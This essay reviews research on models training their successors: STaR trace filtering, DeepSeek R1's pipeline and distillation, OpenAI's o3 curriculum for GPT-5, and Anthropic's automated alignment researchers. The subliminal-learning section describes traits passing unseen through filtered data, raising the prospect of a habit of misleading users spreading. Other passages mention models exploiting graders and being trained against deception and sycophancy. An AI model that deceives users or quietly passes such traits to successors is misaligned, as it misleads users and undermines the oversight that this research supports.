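Some of the reasoning that passed STaR's answer key was very poor. In one CommonsenseQA question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model must choose where a small dog is likely to be barking. GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer was therefore a tree. Tree was the correct answer, so STaR would have kept the trace. Guessing gets about 20% of these questions right, and Zelikman and colleagues noted that simple word association raises this to about 30%. They expected the problem to be worse for questions with only two options.

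They also found that when they used more random sampling in place of hints, GPT-J more often reached correct answers by bad reasoning. On tasks where the working has a strict format, its working drifted into nonsense and it stopped improving. Singh and colleagues found the reverse with PaLM 2. In their early tests, hints greatly increased the number of correct answers with wrong reasoning, so they dropped hints and relied on random sampling. The difference may come from the models, since a stronger model can stray further from its most likely output and still make sense. In either case, a method for getting answers to harder problems can fill the training set with bad reasoning.

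*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) measured the harm from training on these traces. Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, for five rounds on GSM8K, and in each round the model wrote eight solutions to each training problem. Zhang compared several rules for choosing which solutions to keep. The strictest rule requires a correct answer and then applies three automatic checks, which recalculate the arithmetic, look for quantities that change value without explanation, and reject impossible results such as a negative number of people.

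In the first round, 46,836 of about 59,800 solutions had the right answer. The extra checks rejected about 34% of those. Each run then trained on the solutions that passed its own rule.

| What the loop kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per problem, right or wrong | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| All with the right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
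| Right answer and passed the checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

The unfiltered run is a small example of model collapse, and filtering with the answer key was enough to prevent it. But the answer-key run peaked in the third round and then declined, while the run with extra checks was still improving in the fifth. The gap between them widened, as expected if each model learns faulty reasoning from solutions its predecessor got right by chance. On harder problems from MATH, which none of the models trained on, the run with extra checks rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, while the answer-key run ended at 46.2%.

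Zhang's explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other causes. The checks are crude. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of its readable calculations are right, and a solution with no readable calculations passes automatically. By the fifth round, 12% of correct solutions in the run with extra checks had no readable calculations, compared with 21% in the answer-key run. The model trained with extra checks had therefore also learned to write out more of its arithmetic, which may help whether or not the original traces were sound. Zhang did not run a control that discarded a random third of the correct solutions, which would have been useful. Zhang does report a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions and estimates a wrongful rejection rate of 2% to 4%. The evidence is still limited to one small model that a single author tested on easy mathematics,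 and the same model's score can vary by a point or two between runs.

Even so, the result matters for how long a trace loop can run. A few lucky guesses do little harm in a single round, and the answer-key run was slightly ahead after the first. They become a problem when the loop repeats, as it must for recursive self-improvement. Recalculating arithmetic is also about the easiest way to check reasoning, and no comparable program could check whether an argument about squirrels and dogs makes sense.

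### Why the gains level off

Zelikman and colleagues attributed the levelling off to problems the model never solves, which leave no traces to learn from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer a different explanation, in which gains level off even if the model has some chance of solving every problem. In their theory, a better model gets more of its solutions accepted, so its successor has more traces to train on and improves further. But acceptance cannot exceed 100%, and this feedback weakens as the model approaches that limit. Going from 20% to 40% correct doubles the training set, whereas going from 80% to 100% enlarges it by only a quarter.

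Liu and colleagues turn this into a guaranteed minimum for the next round's score. Let x be the model's current score and n the number of problems it attempts once each, so that about nx solutions pass. The error from learning on a limited sample shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Leaving out two smaller corrections, the guarantee is

next score ≥ 1 − k / √x

where k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of problems grows.

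If k is 0.3, an invented value, a model that starts at 20% has guaranteed scores of 33%, 48%, 57%, 60% and 61% over the next five rounds, and the sequence never passes 62%. The feedback makes the gain grow from 13 points in the first round to 15 in the second, but the gains then shrink towards zero, and the fifth is only 1 point. A model that starts at 10% has too few correct solutions to learn from, and its guaranteed score drops to 5%. One that starts at 80% is already above the ceiling, and its guaranteed score for the next round is only 66%. Using four times as many problems would halve k, which would raise the ceiling to 84% and lower the minimum starting score from about 11% to 2%.

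These figures are guaranteed minimums, and a real model may do better. A correction omitted here lowers the ceiling further when the model does much worse than its average on some problems. The theory also assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem, so it excludes the problems that worried Zelikman and colleagues. A real loop can face both the ceiling and problems the model has no chance of solving.

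Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed the pattern the theory predicts. They ran three rounds with six models of different strength on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a set of school-style exercises.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 70.4% |
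| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 77.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The strongest model had almost no room to improve and ended slightly worse. Three of the Qwen models gained more in the second round than in the first, but their gains shrank in the third. On GSM8K, which was harder for these models, both Llama models ended slightly below their starting scores, while the four Qwen models gained between two and five points. The GSM8K scores were oddly low throughout. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5%, whereas the smaller Qwen model in Zhang's experiment started at 80.5%. The two set-ups must differ a good deal, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

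The number of problems mattered as much as the theory suggests. With 600 GSM8K problems per round, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.5% to 23.5% over three rounds, while with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. It reached 32.9% when the model also got up to 16 attempts at each problem and trained on the first correct one. This fits the earlier example of the Llama model, which got worse at Python after training on only 66 correct programs.

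### Easy problems first

If a model needs a minimum success rate before a round helps it, problems that are too hard at the start can become useful later. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems. With k = 0.3 as before, that is below the minimum of 11%, and training on its few successes may do more harm than good. If a round on easier problems first raises its score on the hard ones to 20%, later rounds on the hard problems can improve it further. In the addition test without hints, GPT-J progressed in a similar way by itself, becoming able to learn each length of sum once it could do the one before.

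Liu and colleagues worked out when ordering problems from easy to hard across rounds beats training on a fixed mixture of both in every round. The steps in difficulty have to be moderate. If all the problems are about equally hard, there is nothing to order, and if the next level is far harder than the last, success on one does not enable the model to solve the other. Each round also needs enough problems. In their tests on finding the shortest path through a network, the ordering mostly began to help at between 2,000 and 3,000 problems per round.

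Liu and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on ten types of exercise from DeepMind Mathematics, which is already divided into easy, medium and hard. They compared the fixed mixture with a strict sequence of one level per round, and with blends of the two. A blend gave the best final score for nine of the ten types. Its advantage over the fixed mixture reached 17 points for long sums of additions and subtractions and 12 points for chains of multiplication and division, but was under one point for three types. The strict sequence did worse than the fixed mixture on four types, by as much as 6.6 points for finding the nearest whole-number root. The average benefit is probably smaller than these results suggest, because they left out types of exercise where the order made little difference.

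Ordering problems from easier to harder lets a model train on problems it would otherwise fail to solve, but each set of problems can still improve the model only so much. In all these experiments, the new and harder problems came from outside the training loop.

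## DeepSeek-R1: filtered traces used to train other models

The self-training experiments with GPT-J, PaLM 2 and Qwen ran for a few rounds on narrow sets of problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much larger case in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the company filtered one model's traces and trained others on them. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in Nature that September. The reviewers' comments led the team to add details about the training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Such detail is unusual, and Chen and colleagues note that outsiders know what happens inside the leading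 laboratories only from what the laboratories choose to publish.

### R1-Zero and reinforcement learning without examples

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Laboratories usually begin by training such a model to imitate written solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human solutions would limit the strategies the model tried. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

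Programs checked every answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It did not use another model to grade the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a model's attempts with one another. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and attempt i, with reward r_i, received an advantage

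A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes the steps in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Without the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so it would count more than twice as much. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Unlike STaR, this method learns from failures, but only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

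The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero's traces also grew longer, and words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek describes this as the model's self-evolution, but engineers also played a part. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a trace, and the score jumped at that point.

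### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek wanted a product, so it used R1-Zero as a source of training data for a new model. This took four stages.

1. **A small starting set.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems. DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using algebra software to compare mathematical answers and simple rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. V3, the assistant that DeepSeek had built from V3-Base, then rewrote the reasoning in clearer prose. People edited some traces into a conversational style as models for the rewriting and checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this set and called the result Dev1.
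2. **Reinforcement learning.** Dev1 went through the same kind of training as R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and became Dev2. The language reward cost a little accuracy.
3. **Rejection sampling.** Dev2 wrote many solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000. It discarded wrong answers, as well as traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where no simple rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set. This produced Dev3.
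4. **More reinforcement learning.** Dev3 trained on reasoning problems and, near the end, on general requests that reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. The result was R1. DeepSeek limited the general requests to the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

The next table gives the scores at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, Codeforces is a programming contest site with chess-style ratings, and AlpacaEval uses a model to judge replies to ordinary requests.

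| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base imitates a few thousand R1-Zero traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base imitates 800,000 examples, mostly Dev2's | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
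| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

R1-Zero took millions of attempts to improve from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Dev1, a fresh copy of the same base model trained to imitate a few thousand of R1-Zero's cleaned-up solutions, scored 59.0%, achieving about 70% of the same gain.

Dev3 is closer to what Gwern described. It learned only by imitation and inherited no weights from Dev2, yet it did better than Dev2 on all four measures in the table. The differences are small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so four percentage points is little more than one problem. On MATH-500, a standard sample of the MATH problems, Dev3 scored half a point lower.

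The effect of the whole sequence is best measured by comparing R1 with R1-Zero. After two stages of imitation and two more of reinforcement learning, R1 was two points better on the AIME, nine points worse on CNMO and four points worse on a set of graduate-level science questions. It was much better at programming, and its score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, doubled from 17% to 34%. It was also far more pleasant to use, which was DeepSeek's stated aim. The traces therefore transferred R1-Zero's mathematical ability to a better product without raising it much. The AIME score may have been near its ceiling, since R1 solved only 90% of the problems even with 64 attempts at each.

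R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek released the model, so training on the test problems probably doesn't explain its results.

DeepSeek's filters mostly checked a trace's answer and presentation, so a readable trace with a correctly guessed answer could pass. The risk was highest for multiple-choice science questions, which had four to eight options, but these supplied only about 10,000 traces, compared with 395,000 from mathematics and 211,000 from programming. Zhang's experiment with a small Qwen model suggests that faulty traces do most of their harm after several rounds, and R1's pipeline had only two stages of imitation.

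### Smaller models that learned from the same traces

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six existing models on the 800,000 examples. Four were Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these models at this stage. All six reasoned better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models, but none reasoned as well as R1.

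The reasoning traces used to train these models came from Dev2, before the final R1 existed, though people usually say the models learned from R1. Dev3 and the six smaller models therefore learned from the same teacher and the same data. Only Dev3, the large model that shared a base with Dev2, matched Dev2's performance.

To test whether a smaller model could learn to reason by itself, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with R1-Zero's method, using the same 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per step. This model did clearly worse than the 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the traces.

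The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does occasionally. V3-Base is far larger and sometimes produced long, self-correcting solutions, which training could then make common. A smaller model produces them less often, so training has less to reinforce. But it can copy the large model's solutions, and good reasoning habits are apparently easier to learn from examples than to discover.

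The comparison is not entirely equal, because the imitating model benefited from all the computation DeepSeek had spent on V3-Base, R1-Zero and Dev2, from human editing, and from 200,000 examples of other tasks. The result shows that a laboratory with a strong teacher should use it, but not that direct training would fail with a longer run or better-chosen problems.

### Where the ability comes from

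Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They think realizing that potential takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large numbers of human solutions.

The size of the training set fits this view. The 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of about 4.3 billion. That is about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3-Base had already been trained on, which is too little to teach the model much mathematics from scratch but enough to change how it used what it had learned.

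Even R1-Zero is not a clear case of self-improvement by Strozzi's no-teacher standard, given what DeepSeek discloses about the pre-training data for its base model, V3-Base. The data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The data also included a large amount of worked reasoning, which DeepSeek thinks helped the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

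These facts suggest that R1-Zero is a case of amplification, but they don't prove it, because the 15.6% starting score measures single attempts. We would also need to know V3-Base's pass@k, at a very large k, on the problems that R1-Zero later solved.

### Later generations of DeepSeek models

An early version of R1 helped train V3, which then helped train the finished R1. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 report on V3 that it had used an internal R1-type model to write reasoning data for V3's final training. V3 then rewrote R1-Zero's traces, judged some of Dev2's answers and supplied part of the general training set for R1. This is AI helping to build AI, but V3 and R1 shared a base model, and V3's work on R1 was mostly tidying up traces and marking answers.

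For V3.2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek trained specialist models for different fields, used their outputs to train a general model, and then gave that model reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that it kept the specialists but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning with a method called on-policy distillation.

Each V4 specialist first imitates examples from its field and then goes through reinforcement learning. More than ten of them then teach a single student. The student writes its own solution, and at every token DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities for the next token with a specialist's. Training reduces

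L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

Here π_θ is the student's distribution over next tokens, π_i is that of specialist i, and w_i is the weight that DeepSeek gives the specialist. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the mathematics specialist gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is

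0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.40

and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's.

Rejection sampling accepts or rejects a trace of several thousand tokens as a whole. V4's distillation corrects the student at every token, across the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, by matching its network's move probabilities to those of its search. But its search became stronger whenever the network did, while V4's specialists stay fixed during distillation. The loss is lowest when the student matches the specialists, so this stage doesn't train the student to surpass them. The student can still become more useful than any one specialist, because it combines their skills.

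Other developers have adopted the approach. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes similar work on the models MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. MiMo's training can combine the teachers' token-by-token scores with a reward for the final result. In principle, the student can then surpass its teachers, since the reward does not depend on their scores.

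The improvement from V3.2 to V4 is not clear evidence of each generation training the next, because V4's specialists were used to train a model of their own generation and much else had changed. V4-Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion parameters against 671 billion for V3.2, a new architecture, and pre-training on 33 trillion tokens. Its base model outscored V3.2's on nearly every benchmark before any specialist was used to train it. V4-Flash, the smaller version, has 284 billion parameters, and its base model also beat V3.2's on most tests, though it scored lower on MATH (57.4% against 60.5%). DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training. It built V4's training text on V3's and removed mass-produced automatic text from the web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, though it used selected model outputs heavily after pre-training.

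### Catching up with a teacher and passing it

A "successor" can be a weaker model that catches up with its teacher or a model that surpasses it. Only the second kind can advance the most capable AI. DeepSeek's results provide much evidence of catching up. The six Qwen and Llama models improved by learning from a stronger teacher but did not overtake it, and V4's final model learned by matching its specialists.

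There is less evidence that a student can surpass its teacher. The clearest comparison is between Dev3 and its teacher Dev2, because both were trained from V3-Base. Dev3 could surpass Dev2 by imitating it because the verifier had removed Dev2's wrong answers from the training data, as in ReST-EM. But Dev3 also trained on software engineering examples from other sources, which probably explains its largest gain, from 25.6% to 44.8% on a code-editing benchmark. R1 then improved on Dev3 through more reinforcement learning, in which new attempts were graded. Both improvements depended on the verifier and on more computation, and both were small in mathematics.

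Companies can also use a competitor's model as the teacher. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly training on the outputs of its Claude models. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions the accusation as an example of how smaller companies can get several times more out of their computing power. This remains an allegation. Even if it is true, a company that trains on Claude's answers can approach Claude's level cheaply, but nothing in those answers takes it beyond models that Anthropic already has.

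This kind of distillation can still affect the pace of AI development. It narrows the lead of the company that paid for the original research and gives that company another reason to keep its best model private, as Gwern expected. It also makes progress harder for outsiders to interpret, because when a follower's models improve quickly from one generation to the next, part of the gain may come from distilling a stronger model built elsewhere rather than from the follower's own self-improvement loop.

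### Traits that pass through filtered data

A verifier checks whether an answer is right, but a trace may also carry other traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, which contained no mention of the trait. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats, and it could even answer like an enthusiast, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

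Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It appeared reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family models through OpenAI's service, and they also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found that traits could pass through filtered reasoning traces as well as numbers, and that the transfer depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Schrodi and colleagues later reported subliminal learning in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google.

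That condition makes sense if the signal lies in the details of the teacher's probabilities. A liking for cats might make the teacher slightly more likely to produce some numbers. Training a student with the same underlying weights to reproduce those numbers may also produce the liking, whereas in a model with different weights the numbers have no particular connection with cats.

If this is right, traits are more likely to spread through trace loops than through distillation between companies. R1-Zero and Dev2 were both trained from V3-Base, and DeepSeek trained fresh copies of V3-Base on their traces. V3, which rewrote the starting set, also came from V3-Base, so the rewriting may not have prevented the transfer. The Qwen and Llama students had different bases and should have been less susceptible. DeepSeek's filters were not designed to detect such traits. A fondness for cats would be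 harmless, but a habit of misleading users might spread in the same way, even through solutions that are all correct. There is no evidence that this happened with R1.

The effect may also be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by fine-tuning a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, labs that update all of a model's weights have less to worry about. But the effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights.

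## From o3 to GPT-5: what laboratories say about training successors

OpenAI publishes much less about its training than DeepSeek does. The clearest public evidence that OpenAI trains new models on material written by older ones is a statement of under 90 seconds by Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

### Bubeck's statement

Bubeck said that OpenAI had used o3 to write "a high-quality synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. He said OpenAI's breakthrough was to make "the right kind of data", which taught complex topics in a way that the raw web never could, whereas people often see synthetic data as a cheap way to get more text. He said this interaction between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which each generation increasingly helps to produce the training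 data for the next.

The wording comes from a transcript of The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), a rebroadcast of the launch. Another transcript, in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, matches this passage almost word for word. The Sun transcript names the speaker only as "Sebastian", but *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists Bubeck among the presenters. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), includes a replay of the event, but its text doesn't mention the curriculum.

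Bubeck described the techniques as experimental and spoke of "first steps", so he was not claiming that a self-improvement loop was already running.

He also didn't say what the curriculum contained. It may have consisted of o3's worked solutions, as in a trace loop, or been more like a textbook, with explanations and exercises in a sensible order. His comparison with the web suggests a textbook, since models learn mostly from web text in pre-training, and he went on to say that pre-training and reasoning were interacting more deeply. The difference matters because a program can check the answer to a problem, but a chapter that explains a topic has no answer key. If o3 wrote chapters, OpenAI needed some other way to keep o3's mistakes out of GPT-5's training.

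Bubeck gave no figure for the size of the curriculum or for how much it improved GPT-5. To measure the improvement, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5 without the curriculum and compare the two.

### The system card and the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released the same day, has a short section on training data that lists information from the public internet, from partner companies, and from users, human trainers and researchers. It doesn't list data written by models, so a reader of that section alone wouldn't learn that o3 had helped to train GPT-5. The omission doesn't contradict Bubeck, because the list follows the word "including" and also describes OpenAI's other models.

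According to the same section, OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so GPT-5's training included some kind of loop in which the model learned from its own traces, whatever o3 contributed. The card also describes the reasoning version of GPT-5 as the successor to o3, but only in the sense that one product replaced the other.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. This result fits Gwern's idea of training a model on transcripts with the dead ends cut out, but a reward for shorter answers or a better base model could also explain it.

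Without web access, GPT-5 correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and o3 answered 54%. This is roughly what we should expect if GPT-5 learned from o3's explanations, which could reorganise information already in o3 but not add facts it lacked. This is weak evidence, because Bubeck said the curriculum was for complex topics, not trivia. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1%. None of these scores separates the effect of the curriculum from that of the rest of the training.

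### How much compute GPT-5 used

GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, attributes this to better post-training, which covers everything after pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. Its explanation doesn't mention o3's curriculum.

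Before the new reasoning techniques, laboratories usually spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The saving comes from a better training method, whether or not an older model supplies any data.

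This kind of saving has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it catches up after eight months, and each increase after that is a large part of the total compute budget. Epoch AI therefore thought this rate of growth could not last much more than a year.

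Epoch AI also says it is unclear whether the compute used to train a larger model should count towards the total for a smaller model trained on data the larger one generated. The same question applies to GPT-5 and o3. If the earlier model's compute is left out, the later model's total can understate the compute needed to produce it.

Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that o3 could not supply everything GPT-5 needed. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not scale post-training further partly because it lacked enough good data, which takes time to design and collect. This shortage would be hard to explain if o3 could have written such data on demand. However, Epoch AI inferred the shortage from outside OpenAI.

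Although the final training run was probably smaller, OpenAI's spending on research computing was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Under METR's idea of self-sustaining acceleration, progress must speed up without growth in such inputs. The step from o3 to GPT-5 can't show such acceleration, because OpenAI also had far more computing power for experiments.

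### The chain from GPT-4o to o3

Gwern suggested that OpenAI had built each model from the one before, starting with GPT-4o and going through o1-preview and o1-pro to o3. Seven months later, Bubeck confirmed that OpenAI did something similar at the next step, from o3 to GPT-5. This supports Gwern's general idea that a reasoning model is useful for making training data, but it doesn't confirm the earlier steps.

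OpenAI could have produced o3 in at least two ways. It could have trained a fresh base model on o1's filtered solutions, much as DeepSeek trained Dev3 on Dev2's. Or it could have run reinforcement learning for longer, on harder problems, without using o1's transcripts. Either method would have improved on o1, so we can't tell from o3's improvement which one OpenAI used.

One of Gwern's critics pointed out that o1 often got the right answer to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with a wrong proof. The critic thought this would be unlikely if OpenAI had trained the models on formally checked proofs. A verifier that used an answer key fits this pattern better, because it would accept bad reasoning as long as the final answer was right.

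### Whether laboratories keep their best models back

OpenAI began giving GPT-5 to free users on launch day, although Gwern had expected laboratories to keep their best models for training the next ones. OpenAI had also been selling access to o3, the model that wrote the curriculum. Epoch AI thinks that competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, pressured OpenAI to release GPT-5 quickly. A company that needs customers to pay for its computers can't easily keep its best product to itself, and it can still use a model it sells to write training data. These releases don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI had a stronger model it never announced.

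A laboratory might also hold a model back for other reasons, such as poor results in safety tests, so withholding a model doesn't alone show whether the laboratory is using it to train others. A later model built from the same base model inherits that base model's weights, but it learns from the unreleased model's reasoning only if the laboratory also trains it on text the unreleased model wrote. Reusing a base model is ordinary engineering and isn't evidence that a laboratory is training new models on earlier models' reasoning traces.

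### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has described in much more detail how one of its models helped to train another. In an earlier experiment, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to run their own alignment research and asked them to find ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work in August. Its first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

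The "well-characterized" failures are ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. They include deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In the main experiments, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, working in parallel, tried to correct one failure at a time in small public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had four steps.

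1. Claude reads a survey of earlier research and the results of previous attempts, then chooses a training method and the data for it.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules.
3. The program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the score where all five copies can see it.

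The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Claude tries to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is 36%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so Claude can't do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The evaluator disqualifies a method that clearly makes the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

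The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark Claude had never seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Claude's lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

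The rules prohibited Claude from training the small models on Claude's own answers or those of any stronger model. 74% of the methods used text that the small model had written itself. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as in a trace loop. But the experiment doesn't meet Strozzi's no-teacher standard, because a much stronger model chose the method and decided which of the small model's answers it should learn from.

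### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability against 158 for the early Opus.

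Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to address all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made Opus refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. They measured behaviour with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through difficult conversations and looks for misconduct.

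Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it.

The comparison favors Sonnet 5 in some ways. In the experiments with small models, Petri was an independent test, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score directly, and 65% was the best result of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's solution about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure must also address many problems besides these ten. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that a model goes through for other tasks.

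### Designing data and supplying solutions

In a trace loop, the earlier model has to solve a problem before the successor can learn from the solution. A model that designs training data instead specifies what the successor should practise and what a good answer looks like, and the answers can come from a template, a public dataset or the successor.

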